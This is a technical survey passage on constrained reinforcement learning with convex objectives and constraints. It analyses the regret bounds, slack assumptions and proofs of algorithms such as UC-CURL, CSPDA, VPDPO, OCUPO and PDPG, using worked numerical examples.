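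Step 3 is a convex program if the variable is q(s, a, s′), the share of steps on which the agent is in s, takes action a and lands in s′. The flow equations multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown visit frequencies, but q replaces each product with a single variable, which makes the equations linear. The confidence set is also linear in q once the solver splits each absolute value into two inequalities. Under the doubling rule in step 4, the number of these programs grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

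### Why the margin shrinks at this rate

After t steps, the error in the planned average costs is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so the total error grows as √t. The margins must add up to at least this total. Over 10,000 steps, when √t reaches 100, margins of 1/√t add up to about 200, and a suitable constant m lets them cover the errors however long the run lasts. Margins of 1/t add up to only about 10, and their sum grows too slowly for any constant to fix. The logarithm in UC-CURL's margin matches the one in the confidence set.

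Margins that shrink as t^(−1/4) add up to about 1,330, which is more than enough, but they cost reward. To see how much, let δ be the slack, so that some policy has g ≤ −δ. Mix the optimal occupancy measure with that policy's, giving the second a weight of ε/δ. Because g is convex, the mixture satisfies

g ≤ (1 − ε/δ) · 0 + (ε/δ) · (−δ) = −ε,

so it meets the tightened constraint. Its average reward differs from the optimal one by at most ε/δ, since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so tightening costs at most Lε/δ in objective value. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with an extra factor of 2. A margin of order t^(−1/4) could therefore make the objective gap shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4) over T steps, instead of T^(−1/2).

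The actual loss in reward can be much smaller than the paper's bound. For example, raising the two-room robot's entropy floor by a tenth of its slack lowers the best reward by about 0.014, while the bound allows a loss of 0.2.

### The regret bound

After T steps, the objective gap of UC-CURL is at most of order

(1/δ) · L · d · T_M · S · √(A/T),

again without logarithms. T_M is the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. The paper calls this the mixing time and requires it to be finite. (The printed theorem has a further term that grows as ln T, but the proof divides it by T, so this is probably a misprint.)

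The two-room robot fails the requirement, because a robot that always stays in L never reaches R. Suppose instead that every action has the opposite effect 10% of the time. The slowest policy then takes 10 steps on average to change rooms, so T_M = 10, and the fastest takes about 1.1. An earlier version of the paper used the fastest policy's travel time in the bound, until Chen, Jain and Luo (*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, 2022) pointed out the mistake. With one cost, L = 1 and a slack of 0.2, the bound for this slippery robot is about 141/√T, which takes about 2 million steps to fall to 0.1, even without logarithms and constants.

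### What "zero violation" means

The agent can violate the constraint early in learning, according to a footnote, despite the abstract's claim of zero constraint violations. The theorem gives a bound of order 1/T, with high probability, on the positive part of g at the average costs of the whole run, where later slack can offset earlier violations. The total violation, which is this quantity multiplied by T, therefore stays below a constant however long the run. The theorem doesn't give the constant, but if it were 50, the average violation could be as high as 0.05 after 1,000 steps and 0.00005 after a million.

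Optimism makes early violations more likely. The planner can choose the transition probabilities that make the constraint easiest to meet, so it may treat a dangerous action as harmless until the data rule this out. In the first epoch there are no data and the margin is zero, because ln 1 = 0, so the first policy can be almost anything. Brantley and colleagues say that any method that explores without data from other policies must sometimes violate constraints. They suggest that where a violation could injure someone, the algorithm may need to start with data collected in advance.

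### Can the slack assumption hold?

For the version of UC-CURL that doesn't know how long it will run, Agarwal and colleagues assume that

δ > L · d · S · T_M · √A.

This assumption holds only when every policy already meets the constraint, so the agent can ignore the constraint. Each average cost lies between 0 and 1, and g changes by at most L times the sum of the changes in its inputs, so g varies by at most L·d across policies. If some policy reached g ≥ 0, every other policy's slack would be at most L·d. But the assumption requires a slack δ greater than L·d, because S, T_M and A are all at least 1, so no policy can reach g ≥ 0.

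Without the assumption, the early programs may have no solution, and the algorithm has no instruction for that case. At t = 2 the margin is 0.59m, and the theory sets m in proportion to L·d·S·T_M·√A. For the slippery robot, with a proportionality constant of 1, the margin is larger than the whole range of g until about step 7,100.

Knowing a minimum run length T_l helps. The algorithm can then hold the margin at m √(ln T_l / T_l) until step T_l and shrink it afterwards, and the assumption weakens to

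δ > L · d · S · T_M · √(A ln T_l / T_l).

The right-hand side shrinks as T_l grows, so any positive slack is enough if the run is long enough. For the slippery robot, a slack of a tenth of L·d requires about 1.1 million steps. If the run ends sooner, the smaller early margins may not cover the errors. A later monograph, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024), restates the method for linear constraints, with a slack requirement that also shrinks as the run gets longer.

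### Constraints on the whole occupancy measure

UC-CURL's constraint function g takes average costs as its input. To constrain the whole occupancy measure, a designer has to define one cost per state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. Then d = SA, and the regret bound becomes

(1/δ) · L · T_M · S² · A^1.5 / √T.

With 100 states and four actions, this is 400 times the bound for a single cost, so the same guarantee takes 160,000 times as many steps. This bound may be looser than necessary, because the proof bounds the error of each cost separately and adds the results. The total error in visit frequencies is at most twice the error of a single cost that is 1 on some set of state-action pairs and 0 elsewhere.

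The two-room entropy floor needs just one cost because it depends only on the share of time in L. The floor has to use smoothed entropy because UC-CURL's guarantee assumes that g changes at a bounded rate.

The objective is more restricted than the constraint because f takes only the average reward as input. Agarwal and colleagues list maximum entropy and closeness to an expert among their motivating examples, but neither is a function of one average reward.

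### The queue experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested UC-CURL on a queue with room for five customers. At each step, the agent picks one of four service probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.8, and one of four arrival probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.8. It earns more when the queue is short. One constraint caps the average service probability at 0.6, and the other limits how many customers the agent turns away. The best average reward is 4.08 when the transition probabilities are known. Over 100 runs of 100,000 steps, UC-CURL's average reward approached about 4.

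A larger margin constant m reduced violations and lowered the reward, as the theory predicts. A variant that updated its policy after every step earned more reward but violated the constraints more, because its margin shrank sooner.

The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because the values of m it uses can't be the theoretical ones. In this queue, the slowest policy takes about 466,000 steps on average to empty a full queue, which is longer than the simulation. With that value of T_M, satisfying even the weaker slack assumption would require a run of more than 10¹⁵ steps. The objective and constraints are also linear, so the experiment doesn't test the convex case.

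### A fixed margin and a simulator

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the unattainable slack assumption and the cost per state-action pair. Its conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm (CSPDA) handles constraints on the whole discounted occupancy measure. It extends a method for linear constraints from *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021).

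In return, CSPDA needs a *generative model*, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action. The agent can learn about a state without travelling to it, so exploration is no longer a problem, and constraint violations during training harm no one because they happen in the simulator.

CSPDA maintains an estimate of the best occupancy measure, a multiplier for each safety constraint and a multiplier for each flow equation. In each iteration, it draws a state-action pair, usually in proportion to the current estimate and occasionally at random. It then samples one next state for that pair and updates the estimate and the multipliers. At the end, it averages its estimates and derives a policy from the average. This average satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so the policy's true occupancy measure is slightly different. The safety margin has to cover this difference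 as well as the sampling error.

To come within order ε of the optimum, CSPDA needs on the order of

L_f² L_h² · I · S · A / ((1 − γ)² δ² ε²)

samples, where I is the number of constraints, and L_f and L_h bound how fast the objective and the constraints change. With this many samples, the margin in the theorem is 2εδ, or 0.04 for ε = 0.1 and a slack of 0.2. The margin stays fixed throughout training and is never more than half the slack. Any positive slack therefore works, but the designer has to know it in advance, because the algorithm uses it to set its step sizes and to cap its multipliers.

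The best earlier method with zero violation, Triple-Q, needed on the order of ε⁻⁵ samples for linear constraints. For ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, that is 10 billion samples instead of 10,000. But Triple-Q works without a simulator, so the improvement isn't purely due to a better algorithm.

Zero violation also has a different meaning here, because the theorem guarantees only that the constraint holds in expectation over training runs. The theorem would still hold if half of all runs returned a policy with slack of 0.1 and the other half returned one that violated the constraint by 0.1.

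| Method | Access to the environment | Objective gap | Violation | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRL | Episodes | L H^2.5 S √(A/k) | d times as large | None needed |
| MOMA | Episodes | √(min(d, S) d H³SA/k) × 2/sin(θ) | The same without 2/sin(θ) | Boundaries not tangent |
| UC-CURL | One continuing run | L d T_M S √(A/T) / δ | Order 1/T | Above a threshold |
| CSPDA | Simulator | ε after order ε⁻² samples | Zero in expectation | Any known amount |

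Bai and colleagues ran CSPDA 100 times in each of three environments: a random MDP with 100 states and four actions, a 15 × 15 grid with a forbidden shortcut, and a queue like the one above. They used 10,000 iterations for the random MDP, which had a slack of 0.48, and 100,000 for the queue, which had a slack of 0.2. In one version of the queue, they added entropy to the objective. They compared the algorithm only with and without the margin. In the queue, the average constraint value settled at a slight violation without the margin. With the margin, it met the limit, and the objective value was similar. All the constraints were again linear, so neither paper has tested a margin on a nonlinear constraint.

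### How much sharper the linear theory is

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) nearly settles how many episodes an agent needs under a single linear cost limit. Its algorithm learns without a simulator and, if it may exceed the limit by ε, needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for learning with no constraint. MOMA has the same dependence on S, A and H when there are only a few costs. But for a constraint on the whole occupancy measure, MOMA's distance bound translates into S³A²H³/ε² episodes, which is 40,000 times as many for 100 states and four actions.

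With no violation allowed, the linear algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/(δ²ε²) episodes, which again matches a lower bound. It tightens the limit by δε/(2H), so any positive slack works as long as the designer knows it. Its guarantee covers a mixture of all the policies the agent used during training and holds with high probability, while CSPDA's holds only in expectation. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. Even in the easier setting that allows small violations, it solves on the order of (H/ε)⁴ planning problems per episode, or about 10,000 if ε is a tenth of the maximum reward.

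Results for linear constraints are also stronger for a single continuing run. Chen and colleagues had already achieved regret of order √T with a constant total violation, under an assumption like UC-CURL's that every policy eventually reaches every state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) drops that assumption, so its result covers the original two-room robot. Total regret and total violation both grow as √T, which is the best possible rate when an algorithm has to control both. The algorithm adds the running total of violations to the state and penalizes further violations more heavily as the total rises. One number is enough because a linear violation adds up step by step. A convex function of several averages doesn't, so the same approach would have to track a running total for every cost, or for every state-action pair if the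 constraint depends on the whole occupancy measure.

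## Regret bounds for large state spaces: VPDPO

The bounds for tabular methods grow with the number of states, so they become useless when the state is continuous. Suppose a robot arm's state consists of three joint angles and three speeds. Dividing each of these six coordinates into 10 intervals gives a million states, and using 20 intervals gives 64 million. UC-CURL's bound for a single cost is proportional to S/√T, so even if nothing else changes, the finer grid needs about 4,100 (64²) times as many steps for the same guarantee. Without a grid, the number of states is infinite. Counting visits doesn't work either, because the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state.

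Li and colleagues replace the occupancy measure with the average values of a fixed list of features. The regret bounds for their algorithm, Variational Primal-Dual Policy Optimization (VPDPO), depend on the number of features instead of the number of states.

### Average features in place of visit frequencies

The agent acts in episodes of H steps. The designer chooses a function ψ that turns each state-action pair into p numbers, its features. The *embedding* of a policy at step h is the expected feature vector at that step:

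Ψₕ = E[ψ(sₕ, aₕ)].

The full embedding Ψ joins these H vectors into one, and the problem is to maximize f(Ψ) subject to g(Ψ) ≤ 0, with f concave and g convex. If ψ has one entry per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then Ψₕ is the occupancy measure at step h. For any ψ, the embedding is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the set of reachable embeddings is convex and duality still applies.

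A cost limit can still be expressed after this change if the cost is a weighted sum of the features. So can a cap on time in a hazardous region, if one feature is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The designer can also limit the distance between the agent's average features and those of a trusted controller. Because the embedding represents each step separately, it can also express limits that a time-averaged occupancy measure can't, such as a limit on how many robots are in the same room at any one step.

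The embedding may not capture requirements that depend on the whole distribution. Suppose a robot's position x in a corridor runs from 0 to 1, and the features are x and x². A robot that spends half its time at 0.25 and half at 0.75 has an average x of 0.5 and an average x² of 0.3125. So does a robot that spreads its time evenly over the interval from 0.067 to 0.933. The first has the lowest possible entropy and the second is close to the highest, but any function of the embedding has the same value for both. More features would separate these two robots, but no finite list of averages determines a distribution over a continuum. Li and colleagues describe the embedding as representing the visits to every state-action pair, which is true only for table-like features.

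A designer can settle for the entropy over ten zones of the corridor, with one feature per zone. The robot could then meet the minimum entropy requirement by standing at a single spot in each zone. The designer also has to smooth and rescale the entropy, because VPDPO's guarantees assume that neither f nor g changes faster than Ψ.

### One round of the algorithm

Lagrangian and Fenchel duality turn the problem into a saddle point with three dual variables. Li and colleagues minimize the convex loss ℓ = −f, so their dual variables try to make the following expression large while the policy tries to make it small:

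(α + ζ)·Ψ − ℓ*(α) − μ g*(ζ/μ).

Here α is minus the reward vector u from the earlier sections, ζ is the cost vector for the constraint, and μ is the multiplier. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a gradient ascent step in α, ζ and μ, using the embedding that the algorithm predicted for its latest policy.
2. Shorten α to length 1 if it is longer. Move (ζ, μ) to the nearest point of the cone ‖ζ‖ ≤ μ, cut off at μ = Γ, where Γ is an upper bound on the optimal multiplier.
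3. Charge the agent a cost of (αₕ + ζₕ)·ψ(s, a) at step h.
4. Run the latest policy in the environment, and update the set of dynamics that are consistent with the data.
5. From all policies and all dynamics in that set, pick the pair with the lowest expected total cost. Compute the policy's embedding under those dynamics for use in the next round.

A limit on distance, g(Ψ) = ‖Ψ − Ψ₀‖ − ε, illustrates the first two steps. The gradient for ζ is Ψ − Ψ₀, and the gradient for μ is −ε. Suppose both variables start at 0, the step size is 0.1, the predicted distance is 0.5 and the limit ε is 0.3. The gradient step gives ζ a length of 0.05 and moves μ to −0.03. The nearest point of the cone has ‖ζ‖ = μ = 0.01, so μ becomes positive. If the predicted distance were 0.2, the nearest point would be the origin and μ would stay at 0. The joint projection avoids the problem described earlier, in which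 separate players for ζ and μ both stay at zero.

### Two models of the dynamics

Step 4 requires a structure that lets the agent generalize from states it has seen to states it hasn't. Li and colleagues analyse two such structures.

The *kernelized nonlinear regulator*, or KNR, gets its name from Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*. Its next state is

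s′ = W φ(s, a) + Gaussian noise,

where the agent knows the feature function φ but not the matrix W. For a pendulum, φ could contain the angle, the speed, the sine of the angle and the motor's torque, while W would depend on the pendulum's mass and length. These features describe how the system moves, whereas ψ describes what the designer cares about.

The agent estimates W by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large entries. It then keeps every W that satisfies

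‖(W − Ŵ) Λ^(1/2)‖² ≤ R, with Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum runs over all past steps, λ is the size of the penalty, and R grows with the number of features and the logarithm of the number of rounds. This set is narrow in directions of feature space that the agent has often tried and wide in the others. Λ would hold the visit counts if each state-action pair had its own feature. When states share features, the agent learns something from a single step about every state with similar features, so it doesn't have to return to the same state.

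In a *low-rank MDP*, the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·m(s′),

where φ and m each have p entries. For example, an action could lead to one of p hidden outcomes with probabilities φ(s, a), and each outcome could have its own distribution over next states. The agent knows neither φ nor m, only a finite list of candidates for each, which must include the true one. It picks the pair that makes the observed transitions most likely, and keeps all candidates whose predictions are close to that pair's on the data.

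To collect data for step h in a low-rank MDP, the agent follows its latest policy up to that step and then takes a uniformly random action. The bound on constraint violation covers the latest policies but not these random actions, so the agent's violations during training may exceed the bound.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees apply to the mixture of all T policies and hold with high probability. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate models. B is the greatest length of ψ(s, a), and A is the number of actions.

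| Dynamics | Objective gap | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| KNR | BΓ√(H/T) + BHp/√T | BHp/√T |
| Low-rank MDP | BΓ√(H/T) + Bp√(HA/T) | Bp√(HA/T) |

The bounds don't depend on the number of states, and the KNR bound also allows continuous actions. But the bounds are still large. With 20 features, 50 steps and B = 1, the KNR bound on the violation is 1,000/√T, which takes 100 million episodes to fall to 0.1. Doubling the number of features quadruples the number of episodes needed.

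For ordinary costs, the KNR result matches an earlier bound. Kakade and colleagues prove a total regret of order p√(H³T) when each step costs at most 1 and the state has no more dimensions than φ. The total cost of an episode can change √H times as fast as the embedding, so satisfying VPDPO's assumption requires dividing the cost by √H. Multiplying the resulting bound by √H to undo this scaling gives the same p√(H³T), apart from the term with Γ.

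VPDPO's measure of violation is g at the average embedding, which is even more lenient than the average of g over the rounds. Suppose the two-room robot spends four episodes out of five entirely in L and the fifth entirely in R. Every episode misses the entropy floor by 0.5, so the average violation is 0.5. But the average embedding meets the floor, so VPDPO's measure of violation is zero.

### Why the bounds hold

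Let Ψ̂ₜ be the predicted embedding in round t, Ψ̄ the average of these predictions, and Ψ* the embedding of the optimal policy. Gradient ascent does nearly as well as the best fixed dual variables in hindsight. Against the average embedding, those variables recover f and g exactly, which gives

T [f(Ψ*) − f(Ψ̄) + μ g(Ψ̄)] ≤ Σ (αₜ + ζₜ)·(Ψ̂ₜ − Ψ*) + C B Γ √(HT)

for every μ between 0 and Γ, where C is a constant. The left-hand side couples the objective gap with the violation.

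The sum on the right can be dropped because the planner is optimistic. If the true dynamics are in the confidence set, the planner could have chosen them together with the optimal policy. It chose the pair with the lowest predicted cost, so the predicted cost in each round is at most the optimal policy's true cost, and the sum is never positive.

Setting μ = 0 bounds the gap of the average prediction. For the violation, take μ = Γ and use the fact from duality that breaking the constraint by g raises the objective by at most μ*g, where μ* is the optimal multiplier. This leaves

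(Γ − μ*) g(Ψ̄) ≤ C B Γ √(H/T).

The inequality controls the violation only if Γ is clearly larger than μ*, and the lemma in the proof requires Γ ≥ 2μ*. But Li and colleagues define Γ as the bound from Slater's condition, which guarantees only Γ ≥ μ*. In the two-room example, the policy with an L-share of 0.7 gives a bound of 0.90, which is less than 2μ* = 1.44. Setting Γ to twice the Slater bound satisfies the lemma's requirement.

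The last part of the proof compares the predicted embeddings with the true ones. For any vector x of length 1, x·Ψ is the expected total of an ordinary cost, so the error in that direction is the difference between one policy's costs under two models of the dynamics. In a KNR, this difference is at most of order

B√H × Σ E‖(W − Wₜ) φ(sₕ, aₕ)‖,

where Wₜ is the matrix that the planner chose and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Each term is at most proportional to the width of the confidence set in the direction φ(sₕ, aₕ). Whenever the agent moves in a wide direction, that direction becomes narrower, so the widths can't stay large for long. Over T episodes they add up to something of order √T. Since the argument works for every x, it bounds the whole embedding error, and with it the errors in f and g. (The printed derivation drops a factor of √H at this point, although a tighter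 count of the widths should restore the stated rate.)

For low-rank MDPs, the proof uses the features at step h − 1, which determine the distribution of states at step h. Data from past policies therefore also limit the error under a new policy. The random actions ensure that the data cover whatever action the new policy takes, but they introduce the factor √A.

### The planning problem

Step 5 is NP-hard in general, and VPDPO's theory assumes an oracle that solves it exactly. Kakade and colleagues make the same assumption for ordinary costs. They suggest standard trajectory planners as heuristics, or drawing one model at random from a distribution around the estimate and planning for that model. If a heuristic doesn't return the lowest-cost pair, however, the predicted cost may exceed the optimal policy's true cost, and the proof no longer applies. In the low-rank case, VPDPO also needs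 an oracle for maximum likelihood over the candidate models. Li and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the algorithm works with approximate planning.

The mixture is also hard to replace with a single policy. In the tabular case, dividing d(s, a) by d(s) gives that policy, but in a continuous space this requires the density of visits at every state, which the average features don't provide.

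In their review of earlier work, Wolf and colleagues list three common weaknesses of constrained convex methods: they don't scale beyond small state spaces, they need some form of Slater's condition, or their guarantees hold only on average over all rounds. VPDPO avoids the first but has the other two.

### Was VPDPO the first?

ConRL and MOMA already handled convex constraints on expected costs in small environments, and defining one cost per state-action pair extends them to the whole occupancy measure. For these environments, it is therefore too broad to call VPDPO the first provably sample-efficient algorithm for constrained nonlinear optimization over occupancy measures, as Li and colleagues do. MOMA's bounds are also better in this setting. For a problem with several costs, 100 states, four actions and ten steps, VPDPO's low-rank bound on the violation requires about 640 times as many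 rounds as MOMA's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds have a worse dependence on the number of states.

Earlier work also addressed large state spaces. In 2019, Miryoosefi and colleagues showed how to approach a convex set at a rate of 1/√T, but with a remaining error that depended on how well the underlying learning algorithm performed. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) bounded the number of episodes for *linear MDPs*, which are low-rank MDPs where the agent knows φ.

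Miryoosefi and Jin's agent first explores without any reward until it can plan well for every reward that is linear in φ. It then plays a game like Zahavy and colleagues' game, with a cost player that takes gradient steps. For an ordinary objective and a convex constraint on the expected totals of several measurements, the agent needs on the order of p³H⁶/ε² episodes to bring both the objective gap and the distance to the allowed set below ε. The method needs no slack, and it finds the best objective value by binary search, which should also work for a concave f because the condition f ≥ t is convex.

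VPDPO is still new in that it covers KNRs and low-rank MDPs with unknown features, and in that its guarantee applies to the policies the agent generates while learning. Miryoosefi and Jin can't offer a regret guarantee because their agent ignores both the objective and the constraint while it explores.

### OCUPO: concave utilities without optimistic planning

In 2026, Lin and colleagues published OCUPO (optimistic concave utility policy optimization), which avoids the NP-hard planning step. It maximizes a concave function of the occupancy measure in episodes of H steps, but doesn't handle hard constraints. They analyse it for linear MDPs and for *bilinear MDPs*, where the agent knows the features of both the current state-action pair and the next state. The table compares the four models of the dynamics.

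| Model | Rule for the next state | What the agent knows | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNR | s′ = Wφ(s, a) + noise | φ | W |
| Low-rank MDP | P = φ(s, a)·m(s′) | Lists of candidates for φ and m | φ and m |
| Linear MDP | P = φ(s, a)·m(s′) | φ | m |
| Bilinear MDP | P = φ(s, a)ᵀ M χ(s′) | φ and χ | M |

In a bilinear MDP, a few averages are enough to recover the entire occupancy measure. Let ωₕ₋₁ be the expected value of φ at step h − 1. Averaging the transition rule over that step gives

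dₕ(s, a) = πₕ(a | s) · ωₕ₋₁ᵀ M χ(s).

Once the agent has estimated M and ωₕ₋₁, it can compute the probability of any state-action pair at step h without listing the states. The features φ and χ describe the dynamics and preserve the entropy of the full distribution, which VPDPO's features can lose because they describe the designer's goals.

In each iteration, OCUPO estimates the dynamics and the current policy's occupancy measure, and uses the gradient of f at that estimated occupancy measure as a pseudo-reward. It evaluates the current policy under this pseudo-reward, with a bonus for directions of feature space that the agent has rarely tried. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times the action's estimated value, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. OCUPO evaluates only one policy at a time, so it avoids the search over all policies and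 models.

The simplest version collects fresh episodes for every policy and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. A second version reuses old episodes and reduces this to 1/ε². The difficulty is that the old data come from other policies, so averaging φ over them gives the wrong ω. Lin and colleagues instead work backwards from step h, using one regression per step to predict the features that the current policy would reach. For linear MDPs, the second version needs on the order of

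H⁴ [G² p(p² + r) + L² p⁶(p² + r)] / ε²

episodes, where G bounds how fast f changes, L bounds how fast its gradient changes, and r measures the size of the policy class. The mixture of all its policies is then within order ε of the optimum, plus an error from keeping each policy inside that class, which more data doesn't remove.

The bound can be much larger for a nonlinear objective than for an ordinary reward, for which L = 0. For entropy with a smoothing of 0.01, G is about 3.6 but L is 100. If r is small, doubling p multiplies the bound by 8 for an ordinary reward and by up to 256 for the smoothed entropy.

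Lin and colleagues require f to be smooth, with finite G and L. They also require its gradient at a state-action pair to depend only on the visits to that pair, or at most on those to a small, known group of pairs. Otherwise the agent would have to sum over the whole state space to compute a single pseudo-reward. Smoothed entropy and the squared distance to an expert meet both conditions. A penalty for density limits that subtracts the square of each state's excess or shortfall also meets them, because its gradient at a pair depends only on the visits to pairs with the same state.

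They warn that penalties for general constraints need not satisfy the second condition. Take a cap b on the total time in a region, with the penalty

λ [max(0, Σ d(s, a) − b)]².

The derivative for any pair in the region is 2λ times the total excess, so it depends on visits to the entire region. A squared penalty for an entropy floor has the same problem, because its gradient depends on the total entropy. OCUPO's theory therefore covers smoothed entropy as an objective but not this penalty.

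A Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier μ qualifies, because μ times the smoothed entropy is another separable term. But an algorithm would have to change μ between rounds to find the right multiplier, and Lin and colleagues prove their bounds only for a fixed utility.

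## Policy gradients with a multiplier: PDPG

VPDPO and OCUPO learn a model of the environment. Many practical systems don't learn a model. They represent the policy by a neural network and repeatedly adjust its parameters θ in the direction that improves the objective. The network can be much smaller than the occupancy measure. On a 200 × 200 grid with five actions, d has 200,000 entries. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,700 parameters if it takes the agent's two coordinates as input and returns one score per action.

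Ying and colleagues extend this approach to convex constraints with PDPG (primal-dual projected gradient), an algorithm they first posted in 2022. PDPG improves the policy by gradient steps while adjusting the multiplier μ.

### What changes in policy parameters

The parameters θ produce an occupancy measure d(θ). The problem is now to maximize f(d(θ)) subject to g(d(θ)) ≤ 0, which is generally not convex in θ. For example, suppose the two-room robot ignores its location and goes to L with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) at every step. This probability is also its long-run L-share x, so its reward is an S-shaped function of θ, which isn't concave.

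A nonlinear objective also has no Bellman equation. For an ordinary reward, this equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a nonlinear f, the worth of visiting one state depends on how often the policy visits the others. For example, the robot's pseudo-reward for R rose from −0.22 to 0.44 as its L-share went from 0.5 to 0.8.

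Proofs for ordinary rewards often use the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for how much one policy improves on another. When f is concave, the linear approximation behind this formula lies above f, so the lemma gives only an upper bound on the improvement, which isn't enough to prove that the algorithm makes progress.

### The gradient by the chain rule

The gradient is still easy to write down. By the chain rule,

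∇θ f(d(θ)) = Σ [∂f/∂d(s, a)] ∇θ d(s, a).

For an ordinary reward, the same formula holds with r(s, a) in place of ∂f/∂d(s, a). So the gradient of f is the ordinary policy gradient for the pseudo-reward, computed at the current policy and then held fixed. The standard policy gradient theorem turns this into

∇θ f(d(θ)) = Σ d(s, a) ∇θ ln π(a | s) Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the pseudo-reward after taking action a in state s. This Q does obey a Bellman equation, but only until the policy changes and the pseudo-reward changes with it.

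For the robot, dx/dθ = x(1 − x), and the Lagrangian's pseudo-reward is higher in L than in R by 1 − μ ln[x/(1 − x)], which equals 1 − μθ. The gradient is therefore

x(1 − x)(1 − μθ).

At the optimal multiplier, about 0.72, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is zero only at θ = ln 4, where x = 0.8. The Lagrangian isn't concave in θ, but its only stationary point is the solution to the constrained problem.

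In practice the agent follows its policy, estimates d from its visits, computes the pseudo-reward and uses the same runs to estimate Q. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) argues that this is about as easy as an ordinary policy gradient. However, an unbiased estimate of d can give a biased pseudo-reward. Suppose the true L-share is 0.8 and the estimate x is 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The entropy bonus for R contains −ln(1 − x), which averages 1.75 over the two estimates, while the true value is 1.61.

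To avoid counting visits in large state spaces, the same paper proposes updating each state's estimated visits from the estimate for the next state. This can't be right, because the flow equations compute visits to a state from visits to its predecessors. If the robot starts in L, moves to R and stays there, the proposed rule converges to zero visits to R, when the true share is 99% for γ = 0.99.

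### The variational policy gradient

An earlier method, from *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020), avoids estimating d. In each round it solves a saddle-point problem over a direction x in parameter space and a reward vector z:

max over x, min over z, of z·(d + δJx) − L*(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖².

Here J contains the derivatives of d with respect to θ, L* is the concave conjugate of the Lagrangian, and δ is a small positive number. By Fenchel duality, minimizing over z turns the first two terms into the Lagrangian at d + δJx. For small δ, this is approximately the Lagrangian's current value plus δ times its slope in direction x. Subtracting (δ/2)‖x‖² makes the best x equal to the gradient.

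The term z·d is the expected return under the reward z, and z·Jx is the rate of change of that return along x. An agent can estimate both with standard methods, without knowing d. But it has to solve an inner optimization problem for every policy update, and the conjugate has to be easy to compute. Ying and colleagues describe both gradients and use the chain rule in their experiment. They suggest the Fenchel approach for the value of the constraint, g(d), when estimating d is too demanding.

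### The PDPG updates

Each round t updates the parameters and the multiplier:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η₁ ∇θ L(d(θₜ), μₜ),

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + η₂ g(d(θₜ)).

PDPG then projects θ onto the set of allowed parameters and clips μ to the interval from 0 to

C₀ = 1 + (M − f(d̃))/ξ,

where M is an upper bound on f, and d̃ satisfies the constraint with slack ξ. Without the 1, this would be the usual bound on the optimal multiplier μ*. The 1 gives μ the room above μ* that the proof needs and that VPDPO's cap lacks. For the two-room robot, with an equal split as d̃, C₀ is about 3.6.

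Suppose the robot starts at θ = 0 and μ = 0. Its entropy is well above the floor, so μ stays at 0 and θ rises as if there were no constraint. Once the L-share passes 0.8, μ begins to grow, but θ keeps rising until μθ exceeds 1. The robot therefore violates the floor for many rounds before θ starts to fall. With small steps, these oscillations die out near the solution because the entropy term is curved.

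With a linear constraint, they need not die out. If a cap of 0.8 on the L-share replaces the floor, the two updates become

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η₁ x(1 − x)(1 − μₜ), and μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + η₂ (x − 0.8).

θ and μ circle the solution forever if the steps are infinitely small, but with finite steps they spiral outward until the limits on μ stop them.

### The hidden-convexity argument

General results on this kind of non-convex problem guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero, within on the order of ε⁻⁶ rounds. Ying and colleagues improve on these results by using the fact that the Lagrangian is concave in d.

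Let d* be the best allowed occupancy measure, and mix a small share ε of it into the current one:

(1 − ε)dₜ + εd*.

By concavity, this mixture closes at least a fraction ε of the gap between the Lagrangian's values at dₜ and d*. Suppose some parameters θ′ produce the mixture, and ‖θ′ − θₜ‖ is at most ℓ times the distance between the mixture and dₜ. That distance is at most √2 ε, so ‖θ′ − θₜ‖ is at most √2 ℓε. For the robot, if x = 0.5 now and x = 0.8 is optimal, then ε = 0.1 gives a mixture with x = 0.53, which moves θ from 0 to 0.12.

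PDPG never computes θ′, because that would require knowing d*. But if β bounds how fast the Lagrangian's gradient changes with θ, a gradient step of size 1/β satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) ≥ L(θ′) − β‖θ′ − θₜ‖²

for every allowed θ′. Applying this to the mixture's parameters gives

new gap ≤ (1 − ε) × old gap + 2βℓ²ε².

Changing the multiplier can then increase the gap by up to 2η₂G², where G bounds the size of g. Adding up T rounds shows that the average gap is at most of order

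1/(εT) + βℓ²ε + η₂G²/ε.

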